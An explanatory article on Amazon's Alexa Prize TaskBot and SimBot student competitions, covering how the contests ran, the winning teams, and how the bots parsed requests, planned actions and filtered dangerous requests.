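# The Alexa Prize TaskBot and SimBot Challenges

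## What were the TaskBot and SimBot challenges, and who won them?

The TaskBot and SimBot challenges were part of the Alexa Prize, a programme of student competitions that Amazon sponsored. University teams built conversational AI systems for Alexa, Amazon's voice assistant, and members of the public tried them at home. Amazon ran the TaskBot Challenge twice, in 2021–22 and 2023, and the SimBot Challenge once, in 2022–23. A TaskBot is a conversational assistant that guides a person through a task such as cooking a dish or fixing something around the house. A SimBot is a simulated robot that carries out tasks in a virtual environment on a user's instructions.

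### Why Amazon added two contests

Amazon announced the Alexa Prize on 26 September 2016. Voice assistants at the time mostly handled short requests, such as playing a song or looking up a fact. *Conversational AI* (2018), an account of the programme's first year, explains that Amazon wanted research on longer and freer conversation. In the first contest, the SocialBot Grand Challenge, teams tried to build a bot that could chat coherently about popular topics for 20 minutes and earn an average user rating of at least 4 out of 5. According to Amazon Science's *Alexa Prize has a new home*, the winners of the first four rounds came from Emory, UC Davis, Czech Technical University in Prague and the University of Washington.

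*Alexa, Let's Work Together* (Gottardi, Ipek and colleagues, 2022), Amazon's paper on the first TaskBot contest, starts from the observation that people also go to the web for help with things they want to do, such as following a recipe or a do-it-yourself (DIY) tutorial. A web search finds the instructions but does not talk the reader through them. So while a SocialBot only had to be good company, the TaskBot Challenge, which began in 2021, called for an assistant that would help a user choose a recipe or home project, lead them through the steps and answer questions on the way. Amazon also gave a commercial reason in *Alexa Prize TaskBot Challenge*, arguing that people's needs grow more complex as they get used to Alexa and that Alexa has to keep pace.

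SimBot had a longer-term goal than TaskBot. In *Alexa, play with robot*, Shi, Ball and colleagues (2023) imagine household assistants that could make an omelette, search the house for slippers or deal with a leaking faucet. Such an assistant would be an embodied agent, an AI system that perceives and acts through a real or simulated body. Amazon chose a simulated agent as a first step towards physical robots and presented it to Alexa users as a game with missions. Amazon's publications date the start of SimBot to either 2021 or 2022. Both are defensible, since Amazon picked teams in late 2021 and the competition proper opened in January 2022.

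The main difference between the two contests is who carries out the task. A travel-booking assistant takes details from the user and books the flight. A TaskBot instead provides information while the user does the work, such as cooking. A SimBot does the work itself, finding the right object in a virtual room and moving it. Amazon therefore had to ask TaskBot users whether they had finished their task, whereas the SimBot software could check the state of the room after every turn.

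Accounts of both contests use a few technical terms. Speech recognition is the conversion of a user's spoken words to text, which Alexa did for all the teams. Many of the bots then used intent classification, which means deciding what kind of request the user has made, such as "next step" or "search". A language model is a program that has learned from large amounts of text to predict and produce wording. Teams used these models to interpret requests and write replies. A baseline is a simple working system that serves as a starting point and a standard of comparison. A benchmark is a test with fixed data and scoring that lets researchers compare systems without testing them with users.

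### How a contest ran

Each contest began with written proposals. For the second TaskBot Challenge, Amazon took applications until 4 November 2022, planned to choose up to ten teams by 21 November and set the start for 9 January 2023 (Amazon, 2022). Agichtein, Johnston and colleagues write in *Advancing conversational task assistance* that Amazon looked for new ideas and for signs that a team could carry out its plan. Each of the three contests had ten sponsored teams.

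Every team received a $250,000 research grant, Alexa devices, free cloud computing and help from Amazon's scientists. The University of Glasgow's *UofG students scoop first place in TaskBot Challenge* (2022) describes the grant as support for 12 months of work. The top three teams in each contest won $500,000, $100,000 and $50,000. Thirty grants and three sets of prizes total about $9.5 million, not counting computing or staff time. In return, according to UC Santa Barbara, Amazon got a non-exclusive licence to whatever the teams developed, while the teams kept ownership of their bots. Amazon also required every team to publish a research paper. Most of the technical detail about the bots comes from those papers and Amazon's own, so it was generally written by people who built or funded the bots.

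SimBot had an extra first stage, before any live users were involved. To advance, teams had to beat a baseline model on a benchmark that Amazon had drawn from TEACh, a dataset of human dialogues about household tasks. Amazon also let outsiders enter this stage, a first for the Alexa Prize according to *Amazon Reveals Alexa Prize SimBot Challenge Competitors* (2022), and unsponsored teams could win sponsorship. SlugJARVIS, a team of PhD students at the University of California, Santa Cruz, came first. Its robot succeeded slightly more than 15% of the time in unfamiliar surroundings, compared with about 12% for the closest competitor, according to UC Santa Cruz's *Team of researchers win the public benchmark phase of new Alexa Prize* (2022).

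The sources disagree on when the benchmark phase ended. UC Santa Cruz reported in May 2022 that it ended on Friday 29 April, while Amazon Science's *Five finalists selected for inaugural Alexa Prize SimBot Challenge* gives June 2022. Amazon organised the challenge, so its date should be reliable, but the university was already celebrating in May, so the ranking of the sponsored teams was probably settled by then. Both dates would be right if Amazon kept the benchmark open to outside entrants for some weeks longer, but this is a guess.

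The teams next attended a bootcamp, where Amazon's staff taught them to use the company's tools. The SimBot bootcamp took place in Seattle over three days in August 2022, and all ten teams left with a running bot based on Amazon's baseline. They then had until the end of October to improve it and get it through certification, the check that any Alexa app must pass before it reaches customers. The TaskBot teams worked from CoBot, a software toolkit Amazon first developed for the SocialBot contest. In the first TaskBot year, Amazon also gave each team a report card before launch on how well its bot functioned and how it handled inappropriate conversations.

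Amazon employees tried the bots before the public did. In the first TaskBot contest, employees began testing on 20 September 2021, and Alexa users in the United States got access on 1 November. SimBot opened to employees in November 2022 and to the public in December. The second TaskBot contest opened to the public in May 2023, the same month SimBot ended.

A user who said "Alexa, let's work together" reached a TaskBot, and one who said "Alexa, play with robot" on a device with a screen reached a SimBot. According to Amazon Science's *Alexa Prize TaskBot Challenge 2 winner announced*, TaskBot users got a short message that they were about to talk to a university bot, and Alexa then connected them to one at random. This made the contest fairer, because a team could not raise its rating by sending friends to its own bot, and no bot got an easier set of users by design. The one exception, in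 the first TaskBot contest, was that users who came back to an unfinished task could carry on with it, and Alexa picked a new bot at random only if they declined.

At the end of a session, Alexa asked the user for a rating from 1 to 5 and invited them to comment. Teams saw their own scores and comments, plus an anonymised leaderboard of all the bots, and kept changing their systems during the contest. The bots people used in the spring could therefore be quite different from the ones Amazon had released in the autumn.

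Five teams reached the final of each contest, but the earlier rounds differed. In the first TaskBot contest, nine of the ten teams advanced from the quarterfinals, which ran from December 2021 to late January 2022, to the semifinals in February and March. All ten SimBot teams took part in the semifinals, which ran from 2 February to 22 March 2023. Eight teams reached the semifinals of the second TaskBot contest. Amazon chose finalists partly on user ratings and partly on the scientific merit of each team's paper.

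The finals took place in private. Amazon trained the judges for the September 2023 TaskBot final on what a good TaskBot does, and they assessed each bot for coherence, helpfulness, engagement and overall quality. For the first time in a final, people carried out tasks as the bots instructed them, making guacamole and folding origami. In earlier finals, a bot could do well without having to handle the pauses and mistakes of real cooking.

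It is less clear how much the public's ratings counted in the finals. UC Santa Cruz (2023) wrote that they counted toward the final SimBot rankings, but Amazon had said only, when it announced the SimBot finalists, that the finals event would determine the winners. Either way, the placings reflect a panel's opinion as well as the public's, so they are not a ranking of user satisfaction.

### The winners

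| Contest | Public release | Closed final | Finalists | First ($500,000) | Second ($100,000) | Third ($50,000) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TaskBot 1 | November 2021 | 18–19 May 2022 | 5 | GRILLBot (Glasgow) | TWIZ (NOVA, Portugal) | TacoBot (Ohio State) |
| SimBot | December 2022 | 3 May 2023 | 5 | SEAGULL (Michigan) | GauchoAI (UC Santa Barbara) | SlugJARVIS (UC Santa Cruz) |
| TaskBot 2 | May 2023 | September 2023 | 5 | TWIZ (NOVA, Portugal) | GRILL (Glasgow) | ISABEL (Pittsburgh) |

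Five PhD students at Glasgow built GRILLBot, which won the first TaskBot challenge. They put much of their effort into illustrating each task with pictures and video. The NOVA School of Science and Technology came second. A year later the two universities swapped places, and NOVA's team, TWIZ, won with a bot built around its own language model.

The leaders had experience from the first contest, but experience did not guarantee a place in the final. Five of the ten teams in the second contest had competed in the first, and only two of those five became finalists. The news article *Amazon Selects Alexa Prize TaskBot Challenge 2 Contestants* lists the other three finalists, ISABEL, PLAN-Bot from Virginia Tech and Sage from UC Santa Cruz, as newcomers. Models and data from the first year, which Amazon had supplied to the teams, may have helped them. New teams in 2023 could start with a record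 of how people talked to a TaskBot, which nobody had in 2021.

The SimBot judges found that SEAGULL completed its tasks with relative ease, understood complex commands and guided users well, according to Amazon Science's *University of Michigan's SEAGULL wins Alexa Prize SimBot Challenge*. The team's nine students combined neural networks with hand-built symbolic rules. GauchoAI's members planned to spend their prize on a physical robot and run their system on it, according to UC Santa Barbara's *UCSB's GauchoAI Team Takes Second Place in Amazon's Alexa Prize SimBot Challenge* (2023). The other finalists were EMMA, from Heriot-Watt University in Edinburgh, and ScottyBot, from Carnegie Mellon University.

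SlugJARVIS won the benchmark phase but finished third once live users and judges were involved. In the benchmark phase, its robot could not speak and worked from records of other people's conversations. In the live phase, it had to talk with the user, ask for help when it was stuck and recover when the user made a mistake, all in a new virtual environment, the offices and laboratories of Alexa Arena. One team's change of position is weak evidence about benchmarks in general, but it suggests that the two phases required different skills.

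### What came next

Amazon's later university competition, the Nova AI Challenge, is about AI systems that write software. In July 2025 the company announced the first winners, in a contest on secure AI coding covered in SiliconANGLE's *Amazon Nova AI Challenge highlights secure AI development under real attack scenarios* (2025). Some teams built coding assistants and others probed them for weaknesses. The University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign won among the builders and Purdue University among the attackers. Some people from the Alexa Prize returned, including João Magalhães, who had advised TWIZ. His team, RedTWIZ, placed second, as reported in CMU Portugal's *Team RedTWIZ Wins 2nd Place in Global Amazon Nova AI Challenge*.

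Amazon also kept the format for the 2026 contest, on trusted software agents. Its *Call for Proposals* (2025) again offered ten teams $250,000 each, with a further $700,000 in prizes. The subject is now the secure development of web applications over a series of exchanges with a coding assistant, according to the rules in Amazon Science's *Amazon Nova AI Challenge*. Penn State's *IST, engineering students competing in global Amazon Nova AI Challenge* reports that the teams met for a bootcamp in Seattle in February 2026, with tournament rounds scheduled from March, a final in September and the winners to be announced in October. Searches found no published result for 2026 and no later edition of the TaskBot or SimBot challenge.

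## How did a TaskBot guide a person through a recipe or repair?

Each time the user spoke, Alexa turned the speech into text. The TaskBot then classified the request, fetched what the user needed (a list of recipes, the next step or an answer) and replied by voice and, on some devices, on screen. The hard part was keeping track, over many turns, of a task that could take an hour and that only the user could see.

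### One recipe from start to finish

Gottardi and colleagues reproduce a conversation between a member of the Alexa Prize team and one of the finalist bots in the first contest. The conversation is a demonstration, not a record of a customer cooking, but it uses nearly every part of the system. The user asks for suggestions on what to cook. The bot offers three recipes from the grocery chain Whole Foods Market, and the user picks rolled ice cream.

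All of this depended on accurate speech recognition. *Bootstrapping a User-Centered Task-Oriented Dialogue System* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2022) reports that Alexa often transcribed "step four" as "step for", which made TacoBot, Ohio State's entry, miss the command. The team listed common errors such as this and corrected them by simple text matching. Amazon also retrained its speech recogniser with recipes, wikiHow titles and transcribed TaskBot speech, which cut the word error rate by 27.8% on a TaskBot test. It planned to release the improved version only when the first contest ended.

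The bot next classified the user's intent. "I want to cook" names no dish, so a suggestion is a sensible reply, while "select rolled ice cream" is a choice from a list. Some sentences contain two intents, such as Chen and colleagues' example "No, I want to know how to wash my car", in which the user rejects one thing and requests another. TacoBot's classifier could therefore assign several of its 11 intents to one sentence, and the bot then discarded any that made no sense at that point in the conversation.

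When the user named a dish, the bot searched the Whole Foods recipes. For home projects, it searched the how-to website wikiHow. Most teams searched in two stages. A keyword search gathered many candidates, and a language model then reordered them by how close they were in meaning to the request. TacoBot widened the first stage by adding related words, so a search for "spraypaint" also looked for "spray" and "paint". The order mattered a great deal because TacoBot presented only three results at a time.

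Once the user has chosen, the bot gives the recipe's 4.2-star rating and number of servings and reads out the four ingredients. When the user objects to heavy cream, the bot suggests milk and margarine instead, then talks about melting butter. Step 1 still tells the user to whisk the heavy cream, because the bot responded to the objection without changing the recipe. Later the user jumps from step 2 to step 6, and the bot congratulates them on finishing the dish, although they skipped three steps and a TaskBot had no way of checking what was happening in the kitchen.

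Cooking also involves long silences. On devices with a screen, a bot could close the microphone and wait to hear "Alexa" again, so that the user did not feel pressed to answer. The screen stayed active for 60 seconds by default, and teams could extend this to 30 minutes. After a longer break, such as a trip to the shop, users could return to an unfinished task, which expired after seven days without activity.

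### What Amazon supplied and what the teams built

Amazon's CoBot toolkit combines Python software, ready-made models and connections to Alexa's services. It handled most of the engineering that any voice assistant needs. The table shows roughly how the work was divided.

| Part of the conversation | Supplied by Amazon | Built by the teams |
|---|---|---|
| Hearing the user | Speech recognition, with alternative transcripts and confidence scores | Correction of common mishearings |
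| Understanding the request | Offensive-language classifier; in the second contest, also classifiers for cooking versus DIY and for harmful requests | Most of the intent classification |
| Finding a task | Search of Whole Foods recipes and wikiHow articles | Better queries, ranking and suggestions |
| Guiding the user | Screen templates, timers, shopping lists, pause and resumption | Control of the dialogue, shorter steps, added pictures and video |
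| Answering questions | General-knowledge answers from Alexa | Answers about the task itself, substitutions |

A bot built on CoBot had several responders, each with one function, such as greeting, search or question answering. More than one could draft a reply, and the bot chose among the drafts. For the second contest, Agichtein and colleagues cut the time needed to release a change from 20 minutes to under five, which they estimate saved 200 days of development. They also enabled CoBot to run far larger language models and let teams redesign the screen templates, which teams had to use unchanged in the first contest.

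### The shortage of training data

In 2021 there were no examples of people talking to a TaskBot, and existing collections of dialogues were mostly about booking hotels or restaurants. To provide some, Amazon turned to Wizard of Tasks, a dataset of 549 conversations and 18,077 utterances that Choi, Kuzi and colleagues (2022) collected from paid online workers. Amazon then gave the dataset to the teams in the second contest.

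One worker played a student who wanted to do a task and knew only its title. Another played a teacher, who had the recipe or wikiHow article and guided the student through it. Each message created a new job that any available worker in the right role could take, so the two did not have to be online together, and more than two people might contribute to a conversation. Workers also labelled the intent of each message and judged whether the previous one was relevant and useful.

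Choi and colleagues used the data to train an intent classifier and scored it with F1, which combines precision and recall and is high only when both are high. Precision is the share of the cases a model puts in a category that belong there, and recall is the share of the category's true cases that the model finds. For cooking, the classifier's F1 was 0.939 on requests for a step, 0.970 on requests to stop, 0.822 on questions about a step and 0.736 on questions about ingredients or tools. The macro-F1, which is the plain average of these four scores and so counts rare categories as much as common ones, was 0.867.

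The models did much worse at generating answers to the students' questions. They made up numbers, in one case giving a baking time of 15 minutes instead of the correct 20, and one model described cheesecloth as a thin layer of plastic.

Nobody was really cooking when the dataset was collected, and the instructions encouraged students to ask questions, whereas a later study of TWIZ found that real users mostly gave very short commands. When the Glasgow team tried to use the teachers' answers as a test, it found many of them incomplete or wrong. It kept 827 of the questions and marked the correct answers in the source texts itself. The original dataset is public, but according to Amazon's *Wizard of Tasks* page, the company is not currently updating it.

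### GRILLBot: recipes as graphs, requests as code

GRILLBot won the first contest with two ideas, one about how to store a task and one about how to interpret the user. In *GRILLBot*, Gemmell, Fischer and colleagues convert a recipe from a website's list into a TaskGraph, a network in which steps and other items are nodes and the links (edges) record what depends on what. The links never form a loop, so the task always moves towards its end.

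A step node holds an instruction, in a short and a long version, with any pictures. Ingredients and tools have their own nodes, linked to the steps that use them. A condition node holds a yes-or-no question, and logic nodes combine conditions with "and", "or" and "not". Other nodes hold system actions, such as setting a timer, or tips and fun facts. In the team's cake example, the bot can ask whether the user wants a glaze and include the instructions for it only if the answer is yes. It can also start the baking timer by itself.

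The team built its TaskGraphs in advance. It took recipe and DIY pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, extracted the steps and ingredients, and linked each ingredient to its steps by matching nouns. The resulting 165,677 TaskGraphs covered more than 95% of the tasks in a sample of user requests. Most were probably simpler than the cake's, since the source pages were plain lists and the team had a separate drawing tool for adding complex branches by hand.

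The second idea was the Neural Decision Parser, a language model that translates what the user says into a command the software can run. The parser writes the whole command at once, whereas an ordinary intent classifier chooses a label such as "navigation" and other code has to work out where the user wants to go. *GRILLBot* (Gemmell, Mackie and colleagues, 2022), a shorter paper on the same system, gives the example "Can you go back to the first step?", which becomes step_select(1). Other commands start a search with particular words, set a timer for a stated time or pass a question to the answering module.

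The parser also reads the context, including the bot's previous message, because the same words can mean different things. After a list of recipes, for example, "the second one" might pick a recipe. The team trained T5, a language model from Google, on about 1,200 hand-labelled turns. The small version of T5 got 62% of the test commands exactly right, the medium one 83% and the large one 86%.

This design let the user go anywhere in the conversation at any time instead of following a fixed script. But a model that writes code can write a command that does not exist. *Open Assistant Toolkit* (Fischer, Rossetto and colleagues, 2024) describes how the version of the software released after the second contest handles this. The system takes no action, and a second language model replies in ordinary conversation and explains what the bot can do.

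### TWIZ: a fixed path with detours

TWIZ, the winner of the second contest, gave the conversation more structure by using a state machine as its dialogue manager. A state machine is a program that is always in one of a fixed set of stages and moves between them by set rules. *TWIZ-v2* (Ferreira, Tavares and colleagues, 2023) lists five stages: greeting, choosing among suggestions or search results, an overview of the chosen task, the steps themselves, and completion. The user's intent triggered each move, so saying "start" in the overview led to step 1.

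The bot handled questions, small talk, fun facts and video on separate side paths. It remembered where the user had left the main path and could lead them back there. This separation also let different students work on different features without breaking each other's code.

A state machine depends heavily on identifying the user's intent correctly, since a wrong guess moves the conversation to the wrong state. TWIZ therefore combined three signals: BERT, a language model the team trained to classify intents; a comparison of how words sound; and hand-written rules. The sound comparison helps when Alexa transcribes a similar-sounding word instead of the one the user said. *Large-Scale User Behavior Analysis in Multimodal AI-Assisted Manual Task Execution* (Ferreira, Tavares and colleagues, 2026) describes the combination as a kind of vote.

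TWIZ also let users search inside a video by voice. A user could ask "When did the chef mix in the flour?" and the video would jump to that moment. The team picked out key frames from each video and had a model write a caption for each one. A second model converted the frames and captions into lists of numbers that are similar when the meanings are similar. The bot compared the question with the images, the captions and the plain text, merged the three rankings and jumped to the top-ranked frame. In a small test with 30 questions about 10 videos, the team judged half of the results totally relevant and 27% not relevant at all, so the feature was promising but not dependable.

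The most ambitious part was TWIZ-LLM, a language model trained to guide a user through the steps of a recipe. The team had logs from the first contest but needed far more dialogues, so it generated 10,000 artificial ones. It used the logs to calculate how likely users were to follow one kind of request with another, such as "next step" with a question. To create a dialogue, a program took one of 1,000 recipes and chose each kind of request at random according to those probabilities. It then added a sentence expressing the request, usually one that a real user had said, and a reply. For "next", the reply was the text of the next step. For other requests, it came from templates, a dictionary, a database of substitutions or an OpenAI model. The team made rare requests more common than in real life so that the model would have enough examples of them.

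The team trained two existing models on this data, OPT, with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and Vicuna, with 7 billion. Reviewers scored their replies from 0 to 2. Vicuna averaged 1.77 on questions about the recipe and 1.48 on ingredient replacements, while the basic version of OPT averaged 1.30 and 0.84. Vicuna also repeated the recipe's steps much more faithfully. The test dialogues were artificial too, so these scores are weak evidence of how the model performed with real users. TWIZ-LLM covered only recipes, and in the live bot it mainly handled small talk, questions and requests that the rest of the system could not interpret, while the state machine still controlled the main path.

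### From small models to large ones

BERT and T5 are language models too, but small ones that a team trains for a single job. Large general models, which can do a new job from written instructions alone, became widespread between the contests. In 2021–22 few teams used such a model in conversations with users. QuakerBot was the main exception. It used OpenAI's GPT-3 to recognise intents, answer questions and shorten long instructions. The TacoBot team instead used GPT-3 to write example requests for training smaller models. Most teams controlled the dialogue with hand-written rules.

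By 2023, after the release of ChatGPT, teams used large models in most components. Agichtein and colleagues describe teams using them to interpret requests, generate training data, shorten steps, write appealing descriptions, prepare prompts for image generators and make small talk. TWIZ offered to invent a recipe from whatever the user had in the fridge. The Maruna team, from the University of Massachusetts Amherst, trained one model to manage the whole conversation. But Virginia Tech's PLAN-Bot team and Penn State's EvoquerBOT team tried language models for intent classification and settled on rules.

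Delay was one reason for holding back. *GRILLBot In Practice* (Fischer, Mackie and colleagues, 2024) compared models for the Neural Decision Parser. FLAN-T5, a small model, chose the right command 83.9% of the time and took about 0.01 seconds. Llama 2, a general model from Meta with 7 billion parameters, reached 88.1% after the same training but took 1.22 seconds. The parser had to run every time the user spoke, and the team had set a limit of 0.2 seconds, so they kept FLAN-T5.

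By choosing FLAN-T5 over Llama 2, the team gave up more than the difference in accuracy shows. Llama 2 had an F1 score of 0.710, compared with 0.574 for FLAN-T5, and was better at requests that needed complex reasoning. But 11.8% of Llama 2's outputs were not valid commands, compared with 1.2% for FLAN-T5.

The GRILLBot team accepted the delay for other jobs. When the bot began using a large model to answer questions, the average time for an answer rose from 0.89 to 1.66 seconds. The team cut the model off after two seconds, so 19% of question requests got a standard reply instead. User ratings still rose by 13% after the switch, but the bot was constantly changing, so the model may not account for the whole increase.

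The large model also let GRILLBot rewrite the recipe after a substitution, which the ice cream bot could not do. The model produced correctly formatted output in 60% of cases, and in those cases it rewrote the recipe correctly for 56% of the replaced ingredients. The team checked 25 conversations in which users had accepted a change and judged that 73% of the replacements would work, 18% were unusual and 9% were wrong.

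The other reason for caution was that language models make things up. BoilerBot's team at Purdue used them to interpret requests and make small talk, but not to answer factual questions. A year earlier, when a user asked TacoBot where to buy peanut seeds, its question-answering model replied that "peanuts are sold at my local stores". The team replaced it with a model that could only quote from the instructions or give no answer. TWIZ's team found that 29% of the short descriptions Vicuna wrote mentioned ingredients that were not in the recipe. Restricting the models by subject made sense because a wrong cooking time or an unmentioned allergen could hurt someone, while an invented fun fact does little harm.

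### Refusing dangerous requests

Amazon did not allow TaskBots to help with dangerous tasks or to give medical, legal or financial advice. If a user mentioned suicide, the bot had to give the number of a prevention helpline. In the first contest, each team built its own filter. TacoBot checked requests against Amazon's list of banned words and more than 10,000 wikiHow titles that the students had labelled. It ended the session if a task was dangerous and suggested something else if the user wanted professional advice.

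For the second contest, Amazon supplied a classifier that sorted requests into six categories: good, harmful, legal, medical, financial and suicide. Agichtein and colleagues wrote a few examples of each and used a text-generation method to expand them to about 10,000. The classifier's macro-F1 was 92.7 out of 100 on examples held back from training, but 57 on real requests from 1 to 17 November 2022.

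Part of the drop is expected when a model moves from generated sentences to real speech. But the second figure is very unstable, because the real sample contained only 7 harmful requests, 4 legal ones and 1 about suicide, and macro-F1 weights all six categories equally, however few requests each contains. The classifier's F1 for the suicide category was 0 if it missed the one request, and 100 if it caught the request and raised no false alarms. That single request could therefore move the overall score by almost 17 points, enough to turn 57 into 74 or 40. One false alarm would cut a perfect score in that category to 67. In the legal category, catching three requests instead of two, again with no false alarms, would add about 3 points to the overall score.

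The score of 57 is therefore a poor estimate of how often the classifier would miss a dangerous request, but it is not reassuring. The classifier scored 97 on good requests and 67 on financial ones, so the other four categories, including those where a mistake could kill someone, must have averaged about 45.

Some teams added protection that did not depend on recognising unsafe requests. Maruna's team used language models to remove harmful, medical and financial tasks from its collection, so the bot would have no instructions to read out if a request got past the classifier. This works for stored tasks but not for recipes and answers that a model writes during the conversation. For those, the Glasgow team also ran CoBot's safety classifiers on GRILLBot's own replies.

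## How did a SimBot turn conversation into actions?

A SimBot had to turn a request such as "pick up the mug" into movements in a virtual room. It had to understand the request, plan the steps and ground the words, which means matching them to particular objects and places it could see or remember. Teams first worked on this with recorded conversations from TEACh, then with live users in Alexa Arena. The two simulators require such different abilities that scores in one poorly predict scores in the other.

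### TEACh: chores by text chat

*TEACh* (Padmakumar, Thomason and colleagues, 2021) paired online workers to do household chores in AI2-THOR, a simulator of rooms in a home. One worker, the Commander, knew the task and could look up where objects were, but could not touch anything. The other, the Follower, could move around and handle objects but did not know the task. They could communicate only by typing. The dataset has 3,047 successful sessions covering 12 kinds of task. The Follower took an average of 55 actions to make coffee and 295 to prepare breakfast.

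The contest used a TEACh test called Execution from Dialog History (EDH). It divides each session into pieces wherever someone typed a message. A model takes over from the Follower and has to carry out the next piece. Amazon kept only pieces with some earlier dialogue and at least one action on an object.

The model receives the messages so far, the Follower's past actions and the accompanying camera images. At each step it outputs a movement, such as forward or turn left, or one of eight object actions: Pickup, Place, Open, Close, ToggleOn, ToggleOff, Slice and Pour. For an object action, it must also give a point (x, y) in the current image to identify the object. The simulator carries out the action and returns a new image. The attempt ends when the model outputs Stop, after 1,000 actions, or after 30 failed actions.

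The score depends on the final state of the room. Success is 1 if the model has produced every change of state that the human Follower produced in that piece, and 0 otherwise. A more lenient score, goal-condition success, is the fraction of those changes that the model produced. Both also have a version that penalises long routes:

weighted score = score × (human's actions) ÷ (the larger of human's actions and model's actions)

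A model that succeeds in 100 actions where the person needed 50 therefore gets 0.5.

In one recorded session, the task is to boil a potato. The first piece requires the model to move the potato, the pot and some items from the sink to where the Follower put them. The pot does not fit in the sink. For the next piece, the pot must end up on the stove, full of water, with a boiled potato inside. One workable sequence, leaving out the movements, is to place a cup under the tap, toggle the tap on and off, pick up the cup, pour the water into the pot, add the potato and toggle the stove on. A model that does everything except turn on the stove gets 0 for success but some credit for goal conditions.

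TEACh has two other tests. In Trajectory from Dialogue, the model reads a whole conversation and must carry out the entire task. In Two-Agent Task Completion, models play both the Commander and the Follower.

Amazon's baseline for EDH was the Episodic Transformer, a neural network trained to predict the human's next action from the text, images and past actions. It succeeded 5.0% of the time on the test set in rooms it had not seen in training. A version that ignored the dialogue scored 4.2%, so the dialogue added very little. Gella, Padmakumar and colleagues (2022), in *Dialog Acts for Task-Driven Embodied Agents*, labelled 39,500 messages by function, such as giving an instruction or asking where something is, to try to make the language easier to use. Using these labels raised EDH success by up to 2 percentage points.

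### JARVIS and DANLI: planning with symbols

In the benchmark phase, the baseline was the Episodic Transformer, and the SlugJARVIS team won with its system, JARVIS. *JARVIS* (Zheng, Zhou and colleagues, 2022) reports that the system raised the success rate in unseen rooms from 6.1% to 15.8% on the validation set, which researchers use while developing a system, and from 2.3% to 15.2% on the official test set.

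JARVIS used neural networks to interpret language and images, and symbolic rules to check its plan. BART, a language model, turned the dialogue into a list of subgoals, such as "find bread", "find knife" and "slice bread". Vision models identified the objects in each camera image, estimated how far away they were and marked them on a map. The rules then corrected the list. For example, the robot can pick something up only if its hand is empty and the object is movable. It also needs a knife before it can slice, so the rules added the knife if the plan left it out.

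JARVIS used a standard path-finding method to reach objects on its map. If an object was not on the map, a second neural network, trained on the human sessions, chose the next movement.

Zheng and colleagues also replaced the output of parts of the system with perfect information to find out where it failed. With the correct subgoals, success in unseen rooms rose from 15.8% to 30.5%. With correct subgoals and perfect vision, it reached 60.9%. The rules were therefore fairly good at turning a correct plan into actions, and most of the failures came from misreading the conversation or the scene. The rules also reduced the need for training data. JARVIS still succeeded 13.7% of the time when its language planner and movement network were trained on only ten examples of each kind of task.

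DANLI, from the University of Michigan, took the symbolic approach further. Zhang, Yang and colleagues point out in *DANLI* that JARVIS relied on hand-written procedures for carrying out each subgoal. DANLI instead used a general planning program. Given a list of possible actions, the conditions each one requires and the changes it causes, the program searched for a sequence that would achieve the subgoal. DANLI also tracked individual objects and their state, so it could tell a clean mug from a dirty one.

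If the robot needed a mug but had not seen one, DANLI assumed one existed somewhere and planned to search for it, go to it and pick it up. When an action failed, it made a new plan or tried a remedy, such as clearing a full sink. In unseen test rooms, DANLI succeeded 16.7% of the time, compared with 7.4% for the Episodic Transformer. In sessions where it had to search for an object, it succeeded only 3.7% of the time.

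The EDH scores of JARVIS and DANLI are not directly comparable because they come from different divisions of the data. The baseline's score also varies between papers, so the gain over the baseline within one paper is more informative. The two systems can be compared directly on Trajectory from Dialogue, where DANLI succeeded in 8.0% of unseen validation rooms and JARVIS in 1.8%. JARVIS had trained for that test, while DANLI was not retrained for it.

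### The case against copying people

*Don't Copy the Teacher* (Min, Zhu and colleagues, 2022) argues that records of human actions are bad both for training models and for scoring them. People doing chores in a simulator wander, try things out and make mistakes, yet EDH treats the changes they made as the correct answer. If the Follower happened to leave the coffee machine off, a model could fail for leaving it on, even though nobody mentioned the machine.

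Amazon had already filtered the data to count only changes that helped with the task, but Min and colleagues still found changes with no direct link to the dialogue in 36% of the demonstrations in unseen validation rooms. They also found that some pieces are so short that the next action is almost obvious, an error that favours the models.

Their evidence on training is stronger. In about 28% of the human demonstrations, the Follower put an object down and immediately picked it up again, or picked one up and immediately put it down. The Episodic Transformer, which learned by imitation, did this in 47% of tasks in unseen rooms, sometimes ten or more times in a row. Two modular systems did it less often. Symbiote, which planned at a higher level, did it in 2.5% of tasks, and FILM did it in none.

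None of the three models made proper use of answers to questions. Min and colleagues looked at tasks in which the Follower had taken an object out of a closed container, where a model would benefit from being told the object's location. These tasks made up about a quarter of the validation data. The models sometimes succeeded by finding another object of the same kind, but they never succeeded by using the location given in the dialogue.

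EDH scores therefore measure only roughly how well a robot follows a conversation. This flaw probably does not explain planning's advantage over imitation, since DANLI also beat the baseline on Trajectory from Dialogue, which is scored on the finished task rather than the human's intermediate steps.

These results are from 2022. Padmakumar, İnan and colleagues (2023), in *Multimodal Embodied Plan Prediction Augmented with Synthetic Embodied Dialogue*, reached 22.3% on EDH in unseen test rooms. Their model predicted only the object actions, and separate software carried them out using the simulator's record of where things were, so this score is not comparable with JARVIS's either. The same software succeeded 63.2% of the time with plans taken from the human sessions, so a model that predicted better plans could score much higher.

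A search found no TEACh results from 2025 or 2026, so the best current score is unknown, and the older scores don't show what today's models could do. Some recent work tests general-purpose models on broader collections of tasks. *Are Frontier VLM Agents Ready to Be Robot Generalists?* (2026), for example, uses 1,000 cases from 32 existing sources and a new benchmark. The collection is called Embodied Agent Arena and is unrelated to Alexa Arena.

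### Alexa Arena: from a spoken request to a reply

Alexa Arena, the setting for the live contest, was designed to be fun to use. It has 336 objects, each with some of 14 properties that determine what the robot can do with it (Gao, Thattai and colleagues, *Alexa Arena*, 2023). The robot can switch on a 3D printer but cannot pick it up, and the printer makes toys only if it has power. Fantastical objects include a time machine that repairs broken things and a freeze ray that can be used instead of a fridge.

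Shi and colleagues use the request "Get me a spanner from the robotics lab" to explain how the parts worked together:

1. Alexa converts the speech to text.
2. Amazon's software sends the text to the team's model, along with an image from the robot's camera.
3. The model returns some actions, a reply to the user, or both.
4. Arena carries out the actions and streams video to the user's screen. The model gets a new image and can choose more actions, for instance to look around the lab and then pick up the spanner.
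5. When the model has finished or needs to speak, Alexa plays the reply and opens the microphone.

The screen showed the user the mission and its subgoals, but the robot had to work them out from what the user said. GauchoAI therefore made suggestions based on the situation. For example, if the robot was at a microwave with something that could be heated, GauchoAI would suggest heating it.

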